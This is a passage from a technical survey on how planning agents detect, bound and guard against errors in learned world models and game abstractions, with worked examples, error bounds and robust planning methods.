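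A state and an action can also each be familiar when their combination is new. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model output an amount of evidence, S, with each prediction. With the paper's settings, for example, the model's *doubt* is 2/(2 + S), which is 1 when S is 0 and 0.01 when S is 198. A penalty during training pulls S towards zero, so S should stay high only for combinations the agent has tried.

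One study compared a measure called doubt with seventeen others on four world models. In one test, a sealed door in a maze was opened after training, and each measure was checked for whether it was higher in the new room. The AUROC of doubt ranged from 0.77 to 0.96. One type of ensemble scored 0.83 on one world model but only 0.33 on two others. Many of the measures rated the new room as *more* familiar than the rest of the maze, because its walls looked like those the model had seen in training. In a separate demonstration, which consisted of a single pair of runs, an agent that turned back when its doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

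### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues propose a *round-trip check*, which tests whether a plan's actions match the states that the model predicts for them. They train a small network on recorded data to infer the action an agent took between two successive states. During planning, they apply this network to the predicted states and penalize the plan by the squared difference between the inferred and planned actions.

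These world models predict one state for every five actions, so two successive states don't reveal the individual actions between them. For example, moving right by 1, 3 and 2 units leads to the same place as moving right by 2 units three times. The check therefore compares only the sum of the actions. In a second two-room task, the network predicted these sums almost perfectly but predicted single actions no better than guessing their average would.

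The table shows how often the final plan succeeded when the agent could not replan. The two-room results cover 148 problems, and the cube results cover 200.

| Method | Two rooms | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 39% | 64% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% |
| Search stopped early | 56% | 68% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% | |
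| Check on single actions | 64% | 71% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% |

Unlike in Wang's arena, the disagreement penalty helped in this task, but it helped less than the round-trip check. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. When the agent could replan, the check raised success from 70% to 81% with the cube but only from 88% to 89% in the two-room task.

The check did not significantly improve the success rate of planners that rarely lost a working plan during the search, and in one such case the rate fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how often a planner loses working plans. The check also can't detect a false prediction that is consistent with the actions. For example, if a model correctly predicts that a robot will drive onto a bridge but fails to predict that the bridge will collapse, the predicted movement still matches the actions,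 so the check misses the error.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

After a system acts, it can detect a changed environment by comparing its prediction with what happened. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces this method back to 2006. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) sets the alarm threshold from the range of observations the model itself predicts, so a designer doesn't have to choose one.

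However, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that prediction error correlated poorly with planning success for both models it examined. In the maze with the opened door, next-image prediction error had an AUROC between 0.10 and 0.50 for detecting the new room. For three of the four world models, the error was usually lower in the new room than in familiar ones.

In the two-route problem, comparing predictions with outcomes works after a short delay. Under the merged model, going has a 10% chance of a reward of −2, so one such loss is unsurprising, but three in a row have a probability of only one in 1,000. An agent that stopped at that point would have made three bad trips, whereas an agent that only updates its average makes 36. The comparison doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal, or once the agent has settled on taking route 2 and staying, because its predictions then always come true.

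A bad outcome also doesn't show which part of the system to fix. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an agent that has three actions but considers only the first two. Its model predicts that every action earns nothing, so the agent takes the first one and earns nothing. The model is at fault if the second action would have earned a reward, but if only the third would have, the agent should have considered more actions. The records are identical in both cases, however long the agent continues, and only trying the second action can distinguish them.

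### Trusting a comparison between two actions

Zhu and colleagues argue that trust in a model should be judged separately for each comparison between two courses of action, because a model can be reliable for one comparison and misleading for another. Suppose an agent's usual action succeeds 50% of the time and a second action succeeds 49% of the time, but the model predicts 51% for the second action and is right about everything else. If success is worth 100, the model predicts that switching will gain 1 on average, when it will lose 1. If the two success rates were closer, an even smaller error would be enough to make the worse action look better.

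If a third action succeeds 75% of the time, switching to it gains 25, and an error of two percentage points can't turn that gain into a loss. The same model is therefore good enough for choosing between the first and third actions, but not between the first and second. A model can even be wrong every time about something irrelevant, such as the colour of a light, and still value every action correctly.

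Their rule is to switch only if

S − B − ξ > 0

where S is the estimated advantage of the new action, B is a limit on the model's error in this comparison, and ξ is a limit on the error from running only a finite number of simulations. With exact calculation, ξ is zero. If B is 2, the second action gets 1 − 2 = −1 and the agent keeps its usual action, while the third gets 25 − 2 = 23 and the agent switches. A negative result doesn't mean that the new action is worse, only that the agent needs more evidence before switching.

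Gathering that evidence can take many trials when the actions have similar success rates. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that it takes more than 1,650 trials to tell a success rate of 49% from one of 51% with at most a 5% chance of error either way. For 25% and 75%, the bound is only three trials. Halving the difference between the rates quadruples this minimum.

One way to set B is to use earlier comparisons with known true results to choose a limit that the model's error will exceed in at most, say, 5% of new cases. Disagreement or novelty can help predict the size of the error, but neither can serve as a limit until it has been checked against real results. The 5% figure holds only if the new comparisons come from the same mix as the old ones, and it applies to all comparisons, including those the rule rejects. If the rule accepts only one proposal in ten, up to half of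 the accepted ones could be harmful.

Zhu and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions. Across 11,520 proposed decisions, accepting every predicted improvement led to a harmful choice 5.10% of the time, and their rule reduced this to 0.30%. When there is little evidence, a strict version of the rule can reject every proposed decision.

They also report large gains for language models that use software tools, but the published figures are inconsistent. In one test with Llama 3.1, a world model suggested a revised answer to every request, and accepting all the revisions gave a success rate of 22.5%. The rule accepted 55.6% of the revisions. Even if those included every correct revision, and the original answers to the other 44.4% of requests were all right, the success rate would be at most 66.9%, but the reported rate is 78.1%. The artificial worlds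 are therefore better evidence for the rule.

### When every step looks familiar

In the two-route problem, the checks that run before the agent acts can all miss the error. Suppose the records cover 900 trips by route 1 and 100 by route 2, and the agent always went on arrival. The merged model predicts a payoff of 0.7 for taking route 2 and going, but the actual result is a loss of 2.

If we train five models on random resamples of these records, all with x and y merged, their predictions will typically differ from 0.7 by only about 0.03. With 100,000 trips, that difference falls to about 0.003, so more data brings the predictions closer to the same wrong value.

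A novelty check on single steps finds nothing unusual, because the agent has taken route 2 a hundred times and has gone from the merged state a thousand times. If each trip counts as one unit of evidence, Wen and colleagues' formula gives a doubt of 2/1,002, or about 0.2%, for going. The round-trip check doesn't help either. Both routes lead from the same start to the same merged state, so the route can't be inferred from those two states, and the check has to leave it out.

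Zhu and colleagues' rule would reject the plan if given a valid limit, B, on the error. The model ranks the plan 0.2 above taking route 1 and going, when it is actually 2.8 worse, so B would have to be at least 3. But a designer who set B from comparisons between going and staying on route 1 would have no reason to make it that large. Their guarantee for models with merged states assumes that all the histories behind a merged state lead to nearly the same predictions, and that assumption fails here.

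A test of that assumption does find the fault. A description of the state is *Markov* if, once we know the state and the action, earlier history doesn't improve the prediction of what comes next:

P(next state, reward | state, action, history) = P(next state, reward | state, action)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that observes only its current camera image. Two images can be identical even when the speeds differ, so the same action can have different results. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a statistical test of whether recorded states and actions satisfy the Markov property, which means that earlier history does not improve predictions once the current state and action are known. It uses the test to select a model.

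In the two-route problem, the test sorts all records of going from the merged state by route. The average reward is 1 after route 1 and −2 after route 2. If the merged state were adequate, the averages would differ only by chance. Very few records are needed here. With 18 trips by route 1 and two by route 2, the probability that two randomly placed losses would both fall on the route 2 trips is one in 190. With 27 trips by route 1 and three by route 2, the probability that three randomly placed losses would all fall on the route 2 trips is one in 4,060. The designer can then separate x from y, which corrects the plan.

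Real histories are harder to sort. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the past allow more than a million combinations, so the tester has to choose which facts to examine. The choice of outcomes also matters because, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. A test based only on reward would miss that difference.

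The records must also include the same action after both histories. If they come from a person who could tell the places apart and went only at x, they contain no example of someone going after taking route 2, so there is nothing to compare. A novelty check of the route and action together would then work, because that combination is missing from the records.

Above all, the records must contain some trace of the route, even an indirect one such as the penalty of 0.2 that the agent receives only on route 1. If each record begins at the merged state and the routes came in random order, the data contain only 900 gains and 100 losses, with nothing to show which route led to each. A gamble with a 10% chance of losing would produce the same records, so no test of them could show that all the losses came from route 2.

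## Limiting the loss through error bounds and worst-case planning

A designer who cannot detect a model error from the records can still calculate the largest loss that an error of a given size could cause, or choose a plan that does tolerably well under every model that might be true. The guarantees from both approaches hold only if the real world lies within some range around the model, and someone has to specify that range.

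### The simulation lemma

The basic result for a single agent is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its real value. It measures the model's error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

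The maximum is over events E and the sum is over next states s. For example, if an action leads to A 60% of the time and to B otherwise, but the model gives probabilities of 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.05. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Suppose also that the model's rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1−γ).

Let V be a policy's real value, V̂ its value in the model, and D the largest gap between the two in any state. For any state s,

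V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] · V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) · [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

where P and P̂ are the real and modelled probabilities of the next state s′. In the first sum, the model has at most δ of the probability in the wrong place, which changes the average by at most δ/(1−γ). The second sum is an average of later gaps, so it is at most D. This gives D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and therefore

D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

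With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the error bound is 99, which is almost useless when no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attribute much of this looseness to double counting. The original proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so after 200 steps the total is 200%, even though there is only 100% to misplace.

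They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1−δ)ᵗ is left, and the expected rewards at that step differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ. Adding these differences with their discounts gives

D ≤ γδ / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))]

| γ | δ | Largest possible value | Original limit | Tight limit |
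|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because the error in one simple case equals the bound. In that case, an agent earns 1 at every step forever, but its model predicts a 1% chance per step of entering a dead state. The real value is 100 and the modelled value is about 50. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives its safe planning horizon from this form of the lemma.

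The lemma compares one policy's value in the model with its value in the real environment, but a designer wants to know how much is lost by using the policy the model ranks highest instead of the one that is really best. That loss is at most twice the lemma's limit, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it ranks highest, each by up to the limit. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the doubled limit is 99.5. Actual losses can also be large. In the earlier example, where the model made a 1.99% risk of the dead state look slightly safer than no risk, the planner would earn about 34 instead of 100 at this discount factor.

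*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an error bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps H and a final score between 0 and 1. If each simulated step has an error of at most δ, the predicted score is off by at most Hδ plus any error in judging the final state. The system is guaranteed to pick the best option if that option leads the next best by more than twice this total. With δ = 0.01 and no error in judging the final state, a ten-step task needs a lead of more than 0.2 for this guarantee, but a 50-step task would need a lead of more than 1, which is impossible. A model that predicts the final score directly avoids this build-up of error, though its own error still has to be known.

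### How loose the limit is, and where δ comes from

Actual errors are often far smaller than the lemma's limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests the lemma on a small problem about when to replace an engine. With 25 observations of each action in each state, the model's error in estimating the best policy's value averaged 0.50, while the lemma's limit averaged 14.0. With 5,000 observations, the figures were 0.036 and 1.02. The limit shrank at the same rate as the error, staying about 28 times as large. The model led to the best policy in every run, so its errors caused no loss.

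The lemma takes δ as given. In a simulator or a board game, the designer can calculate it from the rules. Otherwise the designer has to estimate it from data. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent observations are enough to be 95% sure that one estimated probability is within 0.01 of the truth. The lemma needs that accuracy for every event after every action in every state, including actions the agent has hardly tried. The observations must also come from the situation the agent will act in, so more records of the old behaviour would not help in the two-route problem.

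Total variation is also a poor measure of error for some problems. If a model predicts that a robot arm will stop one millimetre from where it actually stops, the predicted and actual distributions do not overlap, so δ is 1. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures the error as a distance instead, for worlds without randomness. For its error bound to hold, γ times the largest factor by which a small deviation can grow in one step must be less than 1. At γ = 0.99, deviations can grow by at most about 1% per step. A robot that is starting to fall over would not meet this condition.

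Nobody can tighten the lemma, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement has to come from how developers train the model.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

A similar argument covers merged states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider merging two states only if every action has nearly the same value in both, to within ε, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. They prove that the model's best policy then loses at most

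2ε/(1−γ)²

compared with the real best one. The model's estimate of each action's value is off by at most ε/(1−γ). Its preferred action can therefore be worse than the best by twice that amount, and the agent may make such a mistake at every step, which brings in the second factor of 1/(1−γ).

This bound holds for any weights the model uses to average the merged states, so the agent's past behaviour no longer matters. In the two-route problem, going is worth 1 at x and −2 at y, so ε is 3 and the formula correctly gives no useful guarantee. If going at y were worth 0.9 and route 1 carried a penalty of 0.05, the planner would still wrongly take route 2, but it would lose only 0.05.

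The limit becomes meaningless once ε reaches (1−γ)/2, because it then exceeds the largest possible value. Abel and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments, which puts that point at 0.025. In a taxi task, merging with ε up to about 0.025 caused no loss. Beyond that, the results worsened suddenly, probably because the taxi earns nothing once the model has lost a detail needed to finish the trip. In a ten-state chain and a grid with hidden mines, merging caused little or no loss.

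Abel and colleagues identified which states could be merged by first solving the whole problem. A designer who can't do that can instead merge states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε, but the guarantee is much weaker. For 100 states at γ = 0.95, the limit on the loss is about 1.5 million times ε, which is informative only if ε is below about 0.000013.

### Bounds for simplified games

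In a game, merging also changes how the opponents behave, so a bound has to account for more. Kroer and Sandholm developed several. In *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2018), they pair each possible ending that follows one merged information set with an ending that follows the other, then measure how well the pairs match:

- *Payoff error* is the difference between the payoffs of paired endings.
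- *Chance error* is the difference in how likely later cards or dice are to lead to them, multiplied by the largest payoff at stake.
- *Information error* is the difference in how likely the player is to be in each of the matching situations within the two sets, again multiplied by the largest payoff.

Suppose everyone plays an equilibrium of the abstract game in the full game. The most that any player could gain by changing strategy is then at most

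Σ [2 · (payoff error + chance error) + information error]

The sum covers the player's successive decisions and weights each information set by the probability that play reaches it. If each player makes two decisions and the only error is a difference of at most 0.1 chip between paired endings, no player can gain more than 0.4 chips.

This bound grows only with the number of decisions a player makes in a single hand, whereas an earlier one grew with the total number of information sets, which is over 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em. It also averages payoff errors over chance events instead of taking the worst case. In the worst case, a pair of aces looks as different from a pair of kings as from a pair of twos, because each comparison includes some opposing hand that changes the result. Averaging shows that aces and kings are much more alike than aces and twos.

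The bound requires that, in the abstract game, the opponents took the same actions on the way to paired endings and the player's own later actions match too. Kroer and Sandholm acknowledge that the best practical abstraction methods don't satisfy such conditions, but use small games to show why a bound of this type needs them.

In a simplified version of one of these games, both players see a coin toss. Player one chooses left or right, and player two then decides whether player one gets 1 chip or nothing. Player two receives a tiny bonus for giving the chip after "left" if the coin was heads, and after "right" if it was tails. In the other two cases, the bonus is for giving nothing. A player one who distinguishes heads from tails gets 1 every time. With a model that merges heads and tails, player one gets ½ on average, however small the bonus is. The payoff error is only the size of the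 bonus, but that is enough to reverse player two's behaviour. Kroer and Sandholm also give a zero-sum game in which a player loses ½ by merging, although the payoff error is zero.

They do give an exact formula for the loss that needs no such condition. But the formula depends on the strategies the players end up using, including a best response in the full game, so it can explain a loss but not rule one out in advance.

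They compared the bound with actual results in a poker game played with dice. Each player rolls two dice, one before each betting round, and the higher total wins. Merging the 36 pairs of rolls into 11 groups causes no loss, since there are only 11 possible totals. With eight groups, the bound was smaller than the loss from always folding. With one or two groups, it was larger than the biggest payoff in the game. In a version with correlated dice, the bound ranged from about one to a hundred times the measured loss. This comparison is only a rough guide, because some of the published correlation settings would give negative probabilities.

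Removing actions requires a different kind of assumption. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, replace a continuous range of actions with a few points. Suppose payoffs change by at most 1 chip per chip of difference in the bet, and the model represents bets from 0 to 10 with ten evenly spaced sizes. Every bet is then within half a chip of a modelled one, so the payoff error is at most 0.5 chips and nobody can gain more than 1 chip by switching strategy. This bound requires the game after each bet to have the same structure whatever the bet's size.

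In these games the rules are known, so a program can in principle calculate every error, and nobody has to assume that the model is accurate. The obstacle is computation, because even for a very shallow game with one player, finding the abstraction of a given size with the smallest error bound is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Researchers often measure the result instead, as Li and Huang did by computing an exact best response in the unmerged game.

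A program can also repair its abstraction while solving the game. *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018) presents a program that starts by crudely merging information sets, then runs a faster variant of CFR. If the strategy improves more slowly in the full game than the algorithm's theoretical bound requires, the program restores some of the missing distinctions. It provably approaches an equilibrium of the full game, and in one case it needed only 0.9% of the original information sets. This works for two-player zero-sum games whose full rules the program can consult.

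### Certificates for a partly explored game

Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, show how to bound exploitability without examining the whole game. Their program expands part of the game tree and records only the lowest and highest possible payoffs for each unexplored part. It then solves two versions of the game. In the first, player one receives the lowest payoff in every unexplored part, which yields a strategy that guarantees player one a minimum payoff. In the second, player one receives the highest payoff in those parts, which yields a strategy for player two that caps player one's payoff. The two strategies' combined exploitability is at most the difference between the cap and the minimum. The explored part and the two strategies together form a *certificate*.

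For example, suppose the program has not examined two of the eight payoffs in the matrix game from the section on refinement, but has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 10 for each.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability 8/9, the average income is at least 5.33 against every column, even if both unknown payoffs are 0. If the column player chooses c two-thirds of the time and d otherwise, the row player gets exactly 5.33 with either row. The two bounds are equal, so both strategies are optimal whatever the unknown payoffs are.

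A certificate also reveals the uncertainty hidden by the model that left out column d. That model predicted a value of 6.36, with no sign that it could be wrong. If the program instead treats each entry in column d as an unknown between 0 and 10, the row player's guaranteed minimum is 0 and the cap is 6.36. The large gap shows that the program still has to examine d.

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm assumes that each player is optimistic about the unexplored parts of the game tree, and it expands the parts such players would reach. In a version of Leduc hold'em with 13 ranks and no limit on raises, it found an exact equilibrium after expanding 9.4% as many nodes as there are in the same game capped at 12 raises in a row. A third of those expanded nodes would have been enough. In five-card Goofspiel with prizes in random order, it had to expand 21.7% of the tree.

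Some games have no small certificate. One example is repeated matching pennies in which only one player sees the other's earlier choices. Even an approximate certificate for this game must include nearly the whole game tree.

The guarantee also depends on the payoff ranges. In poker, the rules set them, since nobody can lose more chips than they have. In a war game or a financial simulation, someone has to specify them, and a mistake can invalidate the guarantee. If A's true payoff against a is −20, the row player's "guaranteed" 5.33 falls to 4. When the program has to estimate chance events by sampling, the guarantee holds only with some probability. If payoffs are unlimited, sampling can't provide even that, because a branch with an enormous payoff may be too rare to appear in the sample.

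### Planning for the worst model in a set

A bound tells a designer how bad a plan might be, and the planner can also use that information when choosing. In a *robust Markov decision process*, each action in each state has a set of possible transition probabilities, U(s, a), instead of a single estimate. The planner assumes that the least favourable member will apply:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

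In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed that such problems can be solved with nearly the same step-by-step calculation as ordinary ones. If the set contains every distribution within δ of the estimate, the worst distribution moves δ of the probability from the best next states to the worst one. If death is a possible state, an agent that expects a reward of 1 at every step forever then plans as if it had a chance δ of dying at each step. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it values its future at about 50 instead of 100, the same gap as in the tight simulation lemma.

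This counters the tendency of planning to seek out errors. Let L(π) be the worst-case value of policy π, and suppose the truth is in the set, so that L(π) is never above the real value V(π). If the planner picks the policy π̂ with the highest L, then for any other policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π)

The planner therefore does worse than π by at most V(π) − L(π), the amount by which the worst-case estimate falls below π's true value. Errors about other policies can't add to this loss, so the planner needs accurate knowledge of only one good policy to do well.

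The earlier planner almost always chose one of 1,000 worthless unfamiliar plans over a familiar plan worth 1. If it subtracts 3 from its estimate of each unfamiliar plan, it picks one of them only 3% of the time, and its average return rises from almost 0 to 0.97.

Robust planning can also guard against combinations of events that cannot happen. Suppose a north wind closes one road and a south wind closes another. If the planner chooses the worst case separately for each road, it will plan for both being closed. Uncertainty sets that link the two roads would avoid this, but Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets.

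### The price of caution

Suppose a familiar road is worth 0.5 on every trip. A new road is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. It was open on 70% of the few earlier trips, and the designer considers any rate from 45% to 95% possible. In the worst case, the new road is worth 0.45 on average, so a robust planner takes the familiar one.

| Real chance that the new road is open | Familiar road | New road | Effect of caution |
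|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.5 | 0.45 | gains 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.70 | loses 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.95 | loses 0.45 |

Caution saves at most 0.05 per trip and may lose 0.45. The loss also continues indefinitely, because an agent that never takes the new road never learns how often it is open. A range this wide corresponds to about 13 earlier trips under the usual 95% formula. With 21 trips and the same success rate, the lower end would rise above 0.5 and the planner would switch to the new road. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret would choose the new road straight away, because that road's regret is at most 0.05.

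The case for caution is stronger when mistakes are irreversible. If a model in the set included a 1% chance that the new road would destroy the agent, with a loss of 100, the worst case would be worse by 1, and even the best case would no longer clearly justify the risk.

The 95% range assumes that future trips resemble past ones. If they don't, the designer can widen the range, but the planner then gives up more value by being cautious. In the two-route problem, if the designer suspected that the merged state hid something, they could allow any mixture of x and y. Going would then be worth anywhere from −2 to 1, and the planner would take route 2 and stay. It would avoid the loss of 2 but miss the best plan, worth 0.8. A set that distinguished the routes would let it find that plan, but a designer who knew to build such a set would have had no reason to merge the places.

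### Penalties and stopping states

For large problems with neural-network models, two methods from 2020 made this kind of caution practical. Both learn only from a fixed set of recorded data. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model's predictions seem uncertain. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, classifies each combination of state and action as known or unknown according to how much the predictions of several models differ. In its planning model, any unknown combination leads to a stopping state with a low reward.

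The simulation lemma shows how large a penalty would have to be. If the model's error after action a in state s is at most δ(s, a), subtracting

γ · δ(s, a)/(1−γ)

from each reward guarantees that the policy's value in the model is no higher than its real value. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 per step, almost the largest reward possible. Subtracting that much everywhere would leave the planner little reason to do anything, so in practice developers adjust the weight of the penalty until the results are good. They also replace δ(s, a), which they don't know, with a score such as the disagreement among models. With either change, the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

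Among the newer methods from the previous section, Jing and Boularias's planner also applies a penalty, and adaptive rollout truncation also stops simulated runs early.

Neither method finds the best plan in the two-route problem, where models that merge x and y differ by only about 0.03 in their predictions for going. The penalty for this disagreement is the same after either route, so no weight would make the planner choose route 1. A weight above about 23 would make it stay instead of going, but a designer would have no reason to choose such a weight when the models disagree so little. In effect, these methods rely on the models themselves to estimate how far the truth might be from their predictions.

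### Hypotheses that leave things open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, relaxes the assumption of realizability. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify some features of the environment and leave others open. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result within the set.

For example, one hypothesis might be that every second coin toss repeats the one before it, with no claim about the other tosses. An ordinary hypothesis would have to assign probabilities to those tosses too, and those probabilities might all be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn to bet on the repeated tosses and win every time, even if the process behind the others is too complicated for it to model. Under suitable conditions, the theory guarantees that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent will eventually do about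 as well as the best worst-case result available under that hypothesis.

Worst-case reasoning causes a problem when new information arrives. Suppose an agent has one of two machines and doesn't know which. On each machine, a light turns green half the time. If the light stays dark, the agent gets 0 on machine 1 and 1 on machine 2. If the light turns green, the agent can either press a button, which gives 1 on machine 1 and 0 on machine 2, or take a guaranteed 0.4.

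| Plan if the light turns green | Average with machine 1 | Average with machine 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Before seeing the light, the agent should plan to press. Once the light is green, an agent that considers only what can still happen finds that pressing might yield 0, so it takes the 0.4 and abandons its best plan. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by having the agent remember, for each distribution in the set, how likely the observation was and how much it would have earned on average from the outcomes that didn't occur. With those amounts included, the comparison after the green light is the same as in the table, so the agent presses the button.

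Infra-Bayesianism makes it easier to include the truth in the set because it uses partial descriptions, which are much easier to get right than complete ones. But someone still has to choose these descriptions, and the guarantee does not apply if they are all false. For example, an agent that had merged x and y could hold the hypothesis that going always yields at least 0.5 on average, which was true of its old behaviour but is false after route 2.

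Making the hypotheses vaguer does not fully solve this. In the extreme, a set that allows any action to have any consequence is certain to contain the truth. But every action then has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.
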